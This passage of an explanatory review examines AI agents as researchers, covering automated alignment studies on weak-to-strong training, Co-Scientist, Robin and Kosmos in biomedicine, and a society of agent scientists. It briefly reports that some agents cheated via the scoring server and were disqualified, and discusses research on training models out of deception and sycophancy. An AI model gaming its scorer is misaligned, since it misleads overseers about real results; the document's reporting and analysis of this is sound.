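| EM Posterior | Estimates how the teacher's error rate varies between examples and corrects its labels accordingly | 0.78 |
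| Overlap Density | Trains only on examples whose labels fit the way the student already represents the data | 0.75 |
| MDL Curriculum | Trains on the teacher's most confident labels first, then on everything | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Puts less trust in the labels of examples from which the student learns little | 0.62 |

MDL Curriculum is the most ordinary. It trains the student for two passes on the half of the examples where the teacher is more confident, then for three passes on the full set, with each update half as large. The student first learns a reliable pattern, and the smaller updates make it harder for noisy labels to overwrite it. The two researchers had already tried training on confident labels alone. Adding the other half afterwards is a small variation, but the method's PGR is about three times the best they achieved.

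Wen and colleagues call Overlap Density alien. It works as follows:

1. The untrained student processes every example, and the program records its embedding, the list of numbers with which the student represents it. Similar examples tend to have similar embeddings.
2. A simple classifier learns to predict the teacher's labels from the embeddings, and the program tests it on examples it has not seen. If it predicts a label well, the label fits a pattern the student already represents.
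3. The program checks how many of each example's nearest neighbours have the same label.
4. It measures how close those neighbours are, so that isolated examples score low.
5. It favours examples on which the teacher is fairly sure, ideally about 89%. A teacher that is certain may be relying on a shortcut, and one near 50% is guessing.
6. It puts the four scores on a common scale, adds them with weights and keeps the top half of the examples, balanced between the two possible answers. The student trains only on these.

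None of these steps is strange by itself, and the term "overlap density" comes from human researchers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) introduced it to explain why students can outperform their teachers. For example, a sarcastic film review might contain the word "awful". The weak teacher recognises the word and labels the review correctly. The student sees the correct label next to the sarcasm, learns what sarcasm looks like, and can then judge sarcastic reviews that contain no obvious word. The overlap consists of examples with both an easy and a hard pattern, and Shin and colleagues proposed collecting data from the sources that have the most of them. They detected the overlap differently, by first finding examples on which the teacher is unsure and then looking for others that resemble them.

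EleutherAI had also tried something close to steps 2 and 3. It used a simple classifier and a nearest-neighbour check on the student's internal representations to find suspicious labels, and dropped the worst 10%. This mostly gave worse results than no filtering. The agents' version keeps only half of the data and combines these checks with two others, so it is a new combination of parts people had already published.

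But people did have reasons to overlook it, and the unit distance problem showed that such reasons are better evidence than a high novelty rating. EleutherAI concluded from its failed attempts that plain training on the teacher's labels "may already be close to eliciting everything the strong model 'knows'". A PGR of 0.97 shows that there was far more to gain, at least on this task. Wen and colleagues also report that agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. However, they do not list those expectations or show that they recorded them beforehand, and EleutherAI used different tasks and a different student model. At most, this evidence suggests that people might have taken longer to return to an approach that had disappointed them.

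### Whether the ideas worked elsewhere

The agents had developed their methods on one task with one pair of models, so the researchers tested two of the methods on two other tasks, checking solutions to mathematics problems and checking computer code. They let themselves adjust numerical settings but not change the methods. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

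The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. The technical report identifies the method as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78, but The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports the result as a failure of the winning method, and Anthropic's announcement calls the method the agents' "most effective". If the technical report is right, nobody has yet reported how the best method performs in production.

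The failure is still informative because its likely cause resembles what went wrong on code. EM Posterior combines the teacher's labels with the student's own untrained preferences between two replies, and on production data those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences badly, because they only asked the model to choose between A and B without reasoning first. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

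### How fair the comparison was

The agents put in 800 hours, while two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112. The agents also started with the methods the people had already tuned.

A bigger difference is that the researchers tuned four methods that other people had invented, while the agents were free to invent their own. The baseline therefore shows what careful tuning of existing methods achieves, but it is little evidence of what two researchers would have found if they had spent the week on new ideas. A method as simple as MDL Curriculum could triple their score, which suggests that people could have scored well above 0.23.

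The agents could also submit as many solutions as they liked to the scoring server. Test scores always contain some luck, so the best of many submissions usually looks better than it is. Wen and colleagues admit that this in effect made their test set part of the development process. Some agents used the server to cheat, and Anthropic says it detected and disqualified those entries. The score of 0.94 on mathematics is more convincing than the 0.97 because the agents had not been optimising that method on the mathematics task.

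None of this makes it likely that the agents' lead was an illusion. People might well close much of the gap in a fairer test that gave them several hundred hours, permission to invent methods and the same access to scores. But that would take considerable expense, and the agents needed five days.

### Twenty-eight researchers with eight hours each

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner improved on the human baseline by asking agents for new ideas (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor and could not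 copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

For each problem, the experimenters tested methods on three to five public benchmarks and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third scored zero. The experimenters also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

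Twenty-eight researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year, and each had up to eight hours. They could use AI to search for papers and to write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. On all seven problems, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The size of the agents' lead depends a lot on how it is measured. In Anthropic's summary, agents score 85% on deception and people score 20%. But the 20% is the average of proposals from six researchers, while the 85% reflects the best of more than 150 attempts in a run. The agents' best result was only 20% better than the best human proposal. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's abilities intact. The scoring is harsh on anyone who gets a single attempt, because neglecting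 one benchmark wipes out the scores on the others. An agent would see the zero and fix the problem, but the researchers could not revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct comparison.

Chen and colleagues ran another experiment that helps to separate the quality of an idea from the effort spent improving it. In 30 new runs, agents began by faithfully trying one of the human ideas, then developed it or moved on if something else clearly worked better. In 30 others, agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them. It is equally a sign that the human ideas were no worse as starting points, and that people lost the original comparison largely because nobody had refined their ideas. The result cannot settle which explanation is right,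 since agents were free to abandon the human idea.

The winning methods were mostly conventional. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used versions of one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power-seeking, 95% used another standard approach. When Chen and colleagues made the agents discard ideas that an AI judge considered too familiar, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power-seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41 respectively. These scores deserve little weight, because the experiments on novelty checks showed that such judges are unreliable. The unfamiliar methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations that tested the behaviour more openly, one did much better than the ordinary method and the other did worse.

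The agents' methods transferred better than those in the April study. For all ten problems, they improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also had agents running Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours the agents tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. This is closer to real use than anything in the April study, and the agents may have succeeded because they searched for solutions on the model they were meant to improve. But they optimised for the same kind of simulated conversation that produced the final score, and only for these ten problems, while Anthropic's full training has many other aims.

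### Starting from the best published method

Another way to set a human baseline is to take a published method and ask agents to beat it. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) did this with 107 papers from leading machine-learning conferences. The system reads a paper, lists its limitations, proposes ways around them and tests the proposals on a small part of the data before running full experiments. Other agents test which components matter by removing them one at a time, write a paper and respond to a simulated reviewer. Each paper takes two to three days and costs about $3,800.

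The system improved on 86 of the 107 methods. The average gain was 25.2% but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average. Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 of the resulting papers with the human originals on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means equal. They gave the agents' papers 3.0 overall, 3.5 for the breadth of the experiments and 2.9 for the soundness of the method.

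One of the papers improves a forecasting method that predicts a quantity such as electricity demand by finding similar stretches of past data and using what came next. The agents' version separates those stretches into slow trends and fast fluctuations, learns how much weight to give each, and ignores the retrieved data when it does not help. Across seven datasets, these changes lowered the average squared error from 0.194 to 0.189. This is a sensible refinement that a graduate student might propose after reading the original paper.

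The comparison is also easier to win because the system started with the original researchers' paper and code, whereas they had to find the method themselves. People regularly improve on last year's papers too, so these results mainly concern ideas that people had not found yet. A better score also does not always require a new idea. Nam and colleagues compare their system with AutoSOTA, an earlier system that adjusts existing code to raise a single score. On the four papers from one conference that both systems improved, AutoSOTA had the larger median gain, 5.0% against 2.2%, although it changed at most a few lines of settings in each case.

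*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) offers a clearer case of an improvement that holds beyond the data used to develop it. The agents began with Kermut, the best available model for predicting how mutations affect a protein. They developed their changes on a single dataset of how strongly variants of the coronavirus spike protein bind to a human receptor. Without further adjustment, the new model raised the average rank correlation with laboratory measurements across 217 datasets from 0.657 to 0.700. It ordered mutations by their effect more accurately, but its average error in predicting the size of the effect rose slightly.

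Gao and colleagues also entered their agents in 24 biomedical prediction tasks with public leaderboards. On average, the agents placed at the 74th percentile of human entries. They reached the 97th in protein engineering but only the 46th in biomedical imaging, where each attempt requires training a large model. Leaderboards do not show how many hours people spent on their entries, so these entries are a weaker baseline than the one in either Anthropic study.

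### Whether volume can replace judgment

Researchers often say that AI lacks taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Anthropic replied in April that "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate" for this. For example, if a researcher with good judgment picks ideas that work one time in five and has time to test five of them, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If an agent's ideas work only one time in fifty but it can test 150, its chance is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%.

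AlphaEvolve already relied on this principle. A language model generates variations on a program, an automatic scorer ranks them, and the best ones become the starting material for the next round. The agents in the April study could do more with a failure than such a system, which receives only the score. Wen and colleagues give the example of an idea that fails because training became numerically unstable. A search based on scores alone might drop the whole approach, while an agent can read the training log, correct a setting and try again. The agents therefore combined a large volume of attempts with some judgment about why experiments fail.

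Cost also favours using many agents. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers 150 dollars an hour, while an agent's use of the model cost roughly 4 dollars an hour. At the human rate, the two researchers' week in April would have cost about 17,000 dollars, nearly the same as the nine agents' entire run.

But the calculation assumes that the scorer passes only ideas that work. If it also passes 5% of those that don't, then of the agent's 150 ideas, 3 work and about 7 others pass anyway, so most of the apparent successes are false. Testing ten times as many ideas would produce ten times as many real successes and ten times as many false ones. Chen and colleagues found a version of this problem when they let agents optimise for one benchmark instead of several, and the resulting method did not generalise. More attempts would not have helped, but a better set of benchmarks did.

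The calculation also treats every idea as an independent attempt. If 98% of the ideas are versions of the same technique, 150 attempts amount to far fewer independent ones, which is one reason Anthropic gave its agents different starting directions. In the April research, people proposed those directions, chose the problem and the measure, and built datasets designed to offer no easy shortcuts. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, overlooks much of this work when he writes in *Import AI 454* that proposing the directions was the only meaningful role people had. Anthropic expects evaluation to replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck.

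Running many experiments is also practical only when each one is quick. The methods in the August study took half an hour of training, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and running hundreds of such tests would take too long. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast which experiments will succeed, which would be a form of research judgment, so that agents run only the promising ones.

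Open-ended tasks may have no adequate scorer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research consists of such tasks, and that agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. More output would not cancel out these errors, because the same mistake would recur throughout, and people could become more confident as the apparent evidence accumulated.

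Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong training will eventually help here. If a weak teacher can bring out most of what a stronger model knows, people might use the same methods to train agents to judge research that people can assess only roughly. But the April study measured its methods on tasks with known answers. Without known answers, researchers would have no ceiling to compare the student with, so they couldn't calculate PGR to check whether the training had worked.

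## The view that agents should propose and scientists should choose, as tested in biomedicine

Biomedical researchers can't check ideas about open questions against known answers either, but they can test them on cells and, much later, on patients. The developers of the field's best-known agent systems have settled on a division of labour that suits this, in which agents read the literature and propose hypotheses, and scientists choose which ones to test and run the experiments. Google DeepMind, in *Co-Scientist* (2026), describes its system as "a partner in research". Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on Co-Scientist and a similar system called Robin, reports that both teams expect a scientist to be involved throughout.

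The argument for having agents propose and scientists choose starts from how much there is to read. Gottweis and Natarajan (2025), in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, write that scientists have to specialise, yet insights often come from connecting fields. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, give examples of discoveries that came late as a result. By 2010 researchers understood well how the cancer drug dabrafenib blocks a protein called BRAF. Blocking BRAF also protects hearing, but people learned this only ten years later, from a broad drug screen. Ghareeb and colleagues count similar delays of 22 years for ketamine and 13 for the drug KarXT.

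If such delays are common, agents that search the whole literature could find many ideas that people would otherwise have found only later. The partnership view doesn't require agents to find ideas that people would never have found.

Supporters of this view give different reasons for leaving the choice to people. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system in which a scientist questions an audit agent about everything the other agents did, then picks the next hypothesis. It justifies this design on the grounds that language models do well at literature review and well-defined coding but less well at forming hypotheses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) is more positive about models as a source of ideas and treats breadth as their main strength. It argues that whatever generates the ideas should not also decide which to accept, because a plausible-sounding mechanism may well be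 false.

### How Co-Scientist produces a hypothesis

Google's Co-Scientist is the most detailed example. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, published its design and laboratory tests in *Nature* in May 2026. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints. A supervisor agent turns the goal into a queue of tasks and assigns them to six specialised agents, all of which ran Google's Gemini 2.0 in the published work:

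1. The generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses. It can simulate a debate between experts, or look for intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true.
2. The proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so that the system can remove duplicates and compare close rivals.
3. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. A quick first review discards obvious failures, and a fuller one searches for earlier work. Another kind of review splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one separately.
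4. The ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs. The leading ones go through a debate of several turns, the rest through a single comparison.
5. The evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or deliberately departing from the best ones. It never overwrites the originals, so a bad revision can't displace a good idea without beating it.
6. The meta-review agent looks for patterns across the reviews and debates and adds its advice to the other agents' instructions. For example, if one review in ten overlooks that a drug for a brain disease cannot reach the brain, it can tell the reflection agent to check this every time.

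The cycle repeats until the supervisor stops it, and the meta-review agent then writes an overview for the scientist. Scientists can revise the goal, review hypotheses or enter their own in the tournament.

Gottweis and colleagues measured what some of these parts contribute. The reflection agent gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. The evolution agent's revisions raised precision on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 70.9% to 75.4%. The meta-review agent barely improved how well reviews separated right GPQA answers from wrong ones, with a rise from 0.629 to 0.634 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

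### What a tournament rating means

The ranking agent uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every new hypothesis starts at 1,200. If hypotheses A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the probability that A wins is

*E*_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

A hypothesis rated 1,200 should therefore beat one rated 1,400 about 24% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^0.5) ≈ 0.24. After the match, A's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*_A), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how much ratings can change. With *K* = 32, a win for the lower-rated hypothesis would move the ratings to about 1,224 and 1,376, while a loss would move each by less than 8 points.

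The 24% is the chance of winning a debate judged by a language model, not the chance that the hypothesis is true. A high rating shows that the model picked a hypothesis over others in the same run, and all of them may be wrong. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) contrasts this kind of judgment with methods that use data to calculate the probability of each hypothesis.

Across 203 research goals, the best hypotheses from later in a run had higher ratings than the early ones. Gottweis and colleagues take this as a sign that more computation produces better hypotheses. That may be true, but hypotheses could also become better at winning debates without becoming more likely to be true, because the same model writes and judges them, the evolution agent starts from the winners, and the meta-review agent passes on what won debates.

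Comparisons with people's judgment are less impressive. Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 difficult research goals and gave their best guess at a solution to each. Co-Scientist's hypotheses ended up with higher ratings than the experts' guesses, but those ratings came from Co-Scientist's own tournament. On 11 of the goals, experts also ranked its output against that of three single models without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was a narrow win because the average across four ranked outputs is always 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

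### Leukaemia drugs in cell lines

The laboratory tests are better evidence, because their results don't depend on how persuasive a proposal is. The first concerned drug repurposing, or finding new uses for existing drugs. Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs, and oncologists read its 30 top-ranked proposals for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They chose five drugs for testing, and three of these inhibited leukaemia cells. The most potent, binimetinib, reached half of its maximum effect at a concentration as low as 2 nanomolar, and non-leukaemia cells tolerated much higher concentrations.

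Binimetinib was not an overlooked candidate, because doctors had already given it to leukaemia patients. In an earlier phase II trial, it showed limited benefit in people whose disease had returned or resisted treatment. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge the trial and reply that Co-Scientist proposed a different use, as part of a patient's first treatment and without selecting patients by mutation. That plan may still be sensible.

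A second round was a harder test of originality. Gottweis and colleagues asked for drugs that nobody had repurposed for this leukaemia and that had no preclinical evidence, and gave the system no expert feedback. Experts again picked which drugs to test, this time three, and only KIRA6, which blocks the protein IRE1α, had much effect. Co-Scientist's own novelty review found that people had already studied this protein in the disease, though not with this drug, and rated the idea as moderately novel.

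| Cell line | KIRA6 concentration for half the maximum effect |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM |
| TK6 (non-leukaemia comparison) | 180 nM |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in sensitivity between KG-1a and the comparison cells, which could allow a dose that harms the cancer and spares healthy tissue. HL-60 and MOLM-13 are less sensitive than the comparison cells, so a dose high enough to work against them would harm the comparison cells first. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that the drug suits leukaemias made up of primitive, stem-like cells, but with data from only four leukaemia lines, this is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

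They also tested seven drug combinations that the system had proposed. In MOLM-13 cells the drugs mostly reinforced one another, while in KG-1a cells they reinforced one another in some combinations and interfered in others. Agents are well suited to proposing combinations because the number of possible ones grows too quickly for anyone to screen them all.

An expert needed less than an hour to write the goal for the combination study and about three hours to review the results, which is very little time for several active candidates. But Gottweis and colleagues report no parallel test of drugs that oncologists chose without the system, or of drugs drawn at random from the list. Without these comparisons, it is unclear whether three successes out of five is excellent or ordinary for drugs that already looked relevant to an oncologist.

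### Liver fibrosis and a mechanism that people had already found

In the second test, researchers looked for ways to treat liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. Co-Scientist proposed targets among the proteins that switch genes on and off without changing the DNA, and experts selected three of its top-ranked hypotheses. The researchers then tested drugs against these targets on hepatic organoids, small clusters of human liver cells that imitate the organ. Drugs against two of the three targets reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, which US regulators had already approved for a cancer. Linking a cancer drug to liver fibrosis is the kind of connection between specialities that the partnership view predicts. But the test covered only three targets, all from one ranking and one set of experts, so it is weak evidence of how often such connections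 will hold up.

The third test, which is the most cited, had no comparable selection step because the researchers already knew the answer. They study cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance and are found in many species of bacteria. It had been unclear how cf-PICIs spread so widely. They build their own capsids, the protein shells that viruses use to carry DNA. The group had found that these capsids can attach to tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and that the tail determines which bacteria the DNA can enter. Before publishing this, the group gave Co-Scientist a little background and asked how cf-PICIs come to exist across species. After two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that the capsids interact with a variety of phage tails.

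In this case, the agents reached the same answer as the researchers. This shows that a system working from published material could reach a result at the edge of a field, which makes it more believable that the same system could sometimes do so before anyone else. It can't show that agents find ideas people miss, because the researchers had the answer first. The comparison of speed is less meaningful, because the system spent two days proposing an explanation, whereas the researchers had also tested theirs in experiments.

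The researchers also chose the question, knowing that it had an answer and roughly which facts were relevant. By Gowers's measure, such hints can be a large part of the solution. One success does not show how often the system would fail on other unpublished findings.

### Robin and the charge of obviousness

Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, goes a step further and analyses the results of the experiments it proposes. Its developers applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. According to Ghareeb and colleagues, it worked through the problem as follows:

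1. Robin reviewed 151 papers, listed ten possible mechanisms of the disease, and settled on helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste, a process called phagocytosis.
2. It read about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs, which a language model ranked by comparing them in pairs.
3. The researchers tested the top five. They replaced the waste material Robin had suggested with fluorescent beads, which were easier to get.
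4. Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch, found that a compound called Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. This compound blocks an enzyme called ROCK.
5. Robin proposed measuring which genes the compound affects. The researchers did so, and Finch found a threefold rise in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells to export fats.
6. Robin suggested more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

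Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human scientist who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Someone deciding whether to fund a trial would want to know which figure is right. The main difference in method that Ghareeb and colleagues describe is that the human also subtracted a background signal, but they say this signal was minimal, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap.

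*An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, in The Scientist, reports that people on Twitter called the idea obvious in retrospect when the preprint appeared. Earlier research partly supports them. Researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of macular degeneration. Ghareeb and colleagues also traced Robin's first suggestion of Y-27632 to a single paper, which had shown that the compound improves phagocytosis in this type of cell. Robin's new step was to propose it for the dry form.

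Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, replied that people can debate how obvious the idea was, but that what matters is whether it helps patients. He also welcomed the criticism as a sign that people believe the result. The developers agree that this was no "move 37", the move with which the program AlphaGo surprised professional Go players. White's reply is a reasonable defence of the system's usefulness, but he concedes most of the point about originality. That puts ripasudil with dabrafenib, among the drugs whose new use could already be found in the literature.

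Another of Robin's candidates, KL001, may be more original. In a 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) reported that the system had proposed using this experimental compound, which nobody had given to people, to increase phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm. To their knowledge, no one had suggested this mechanism before.

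The developers' wording has also become more careful. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, they wrote that they had identified "a novel treatment". In the version that *Nature* published a year later, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), they wrote of "promising therapeutic candidates" that worked *in vitro*, that is, on cells in a dish. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes the underlying risk with such systems, which is that people take a hypothesis that is ready for testing to be a discovery.

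### Whether the scientists' choice adds anything

The partnership view assumes that scientists pick better hypotheses than the agents' own ranking does. Robin's developers came closest to examining this. They asked experts to compare its drug proposals in pairs, and used the answers to write instructions for the model that acts as judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten proposals were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice as many as expected by chance.

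When the same pair came up again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time and the experts 61%. Random choices would match 50% of the time, so the experts' choices between individual proposals were close to random, at least on these pairs. A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, so neither figure measures who is better at picking drugs that work. Measuring that would require testing the favourites alongside proposals that the experts rejected or the model ranked near the bottom. The published experiments on Co-Scientist and Robin concentrated on the favourites.

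### Kosmos and the accuracy of long reports

Kosmos, from many of the same developers, starts with a dataset and a broad objective from a scientist. For up to twelve hours, its agents analyse the data and search the literature in parallel, without waiting for new experiments. They share what they learn through a "world model", a structured summary that the system updates after each cycle and uses to plan the next. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code in an average run. Collaborating scientists estimated that the work in a full run would have taken them about six months.

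To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues had experts check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the supporting code or citations. The experts confirmed 79.4% of the statements overall. They confirmed 85.5% of those about data analysis and 82.1% of those about the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together, which matter most for new ideas. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically important ones.

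They present seven discoveries, and count three as reproductions of existing findings and four as new contributions.

| Subject | What Kosmos found | What people had already done |
|---|---|---|
| Cooled mouse brains | Cells recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA | Reached the same finding, then unpublished |
| Solar cells | Humidity during heating largely decides whether a cell fails | Reported the same in a preprint |
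| Wiring of neurons | Numbers of connections follow a lognormal distribution | Reported the same in a preprint |
| Scarring of the heart | Higher blood levels of the protein SOD2 may reduce it | Reported a correlation; their own analysis of the same data agreed |
| Type 2 diabetes | A protective genetic variant may act through the gene *SSR1* | Linked *SSR1* to insulin levels |
| Alzheimer's disease | A way to estimate when a process in the cell starts to fail | Used the statistical method in other fields |
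| Ageing neurons | Loss of certain enzymes may mark vulnerable cells for removal | Analysed the data without noticing this |

Only the last is a biological finding that the people who had the data had missed. It concerns neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where damage from Alzheimer's disease appears early. Kosmos found that one flippase, an enzyme that keeps a particular fat on the inside of the cell membrane, declines with age in these neurons. It then checked whether other flippases made up for the loss and found that nine others also declined. When the fat reaches the outside of a cell, it signals immune cells to eat that cell. The genes that respond to this signal were more active in the brain's immune cells.

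The researchers saw a weaker version of the same pattern in another group's mouse data and a comparable trend in human brain tissue. All of this is evidence that the changes occur together. Nobody has yet restored the enzymes in ageing neurons to test whether the neurons survive, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

The rediscoveries are useful mainly as a check on the system. The preprint of the neuron study was already online and could have been in the models' training data, so Mitchener and colleagues repeated the run with older models and got the same main results. Alongside its rediscovery in the solar-cell data, Kosmos also found that the current falls steadily as solvent vapour increases, a new result that the researchers who had made the cells later confirmed.

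Finding such results in the output takes expert time. A report contains three or four narratives of about 25 claims each. At the measured accuracy of 79.4%, about 15 to 20 of those claims would be wrong, and the report doesn't mark which ones. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims, each with that chance of being true, all five will be true only 32% of the time. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably tell whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant, so finding the valuable ones at scale remains an unsolved problem.

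### How many hypotheses a laboratory can use

In the machine-learning studies, agents could make up for poor judgment by testing hundreds of ideas. Biologists can rarely test that many. Google DeepMind says Co-Scientist can explore thousands of research directions, but the first two leukaemia experiments tested eight drugs in total. In Robin's experiments, the cells had to grow until they covered the dish and then mature for another seven days, which more agents would not have shortened, before anyone could add a drug.

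Suppose that 2% of a system's hypotheses are right and a laboratory can test five. If it picks five at random, an average of 0.1 will be right. Producing 10,000 hypotheses instead of 1,000 doesn't change that average if 2% are still right. If a better ranking raises the share of correct hypotheses near the top to 20%, the average rises to one. So when the number of experiments is the limit, extra hypotheses help only to the extent that the ranking can find the good ones among them. Co-Scientist's design reflects this to some extent, since it uses most of its computation to check hypotheses.

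Measurements on living cells vary, which further limits how many hypotheses a laboratory can test reliably. Halving the random error takes four times as many repeats, so a laboratory with room for 60 measurements can test 20 hypotheses three times each, or five hypotheses twelve times each with half the error. The leukaemia experiments used three repeats, which is standard for a first screen and enough to detect a large effect. A laboratory with a longer list of candidates would be tempted to repeat each test fewer times, and more of its apparent successes would then be due to chance.

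Even a precise experiment provides evidence only about what it measures. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes this point about automated laboratories, where a failure that no instrument measures goes undetected however well the rest of the system works. Binimetinib, for example, was the most potent drug in the first leukaemia experiment but had already given disappointing results in patients. Tests on cells in a dish cannot show whether a drug reaches the bone marrow, what else it affects, or whether the cancer adapts.

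Robots could help with screening by running more of these early tests, and Gottweis and colleagues hope to connect Co-Scientist to automated laboratories. But the later tests, in animals and then in people, take years and cost far more per hypothesis. As agents and robots get better at producing promising candidates, more candidates will have to wait for those later tests.

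## The view that agents work carefully but rarely originate

Agents are limited by more than slow laboratories. Sceptics' best evidence comes from open-ended machine learning tasks, where experiments are quick but someone still has to judge whether a finding matters. They accept that agents do the engineering well, sometimes more rigorously than people, but argue that agents rarely supply the new idea.

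### Ideas that lost their lead when researchers tried them

The first large comparison was evidence against this view. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed them alongside ideas from a language model without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts'.

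The same group then asked 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from the model and the experts. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. When reviewers scored the results, ratings had fallen further for the model's ideas than for the experts', for both novelty and effectiveness, and the model's lead had disappeared. A reviewer who reads only a proposal has to imagine the results, and a vague or impractical idea can easily sound original at that stage.

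Early agents that tried to complete the research themselves did little better. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes six agents, built with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, that worked on four research ideas. Three of the ideas failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth led to a paper at a 2025 conference for AI-written research. Both results come from models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about current systems. But the drop in ratings is a good reason to judge agents by finished research rather than by proposals.

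### A society of 936 agents

The broadest test of finished research is *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 co-authors released in November 2026. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents, which produced 936 studies with code and data. The agents posted their work to a shared server, reviewed one another and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they created. People chose the research topics and set up the hardware and budgets, but left the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. Most of the experiments trained or examined small open language models, so anyone could check a result by running the code.

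Much of the work was careful. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of posting them. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents were willing to publish disappointing results. When other agents recalculated some of the main results from the studies' stored outputs, each one matched what the paper had reported.

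The agents were much worse at interpreting their numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect. Suppose an experiment finds that a new training method raises accuracy by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 5 points. The true effect could be anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 8. The experiment hasn't settled whether the method works, and an agent that reports "no effect" may be dismissing a large improvement. In another case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

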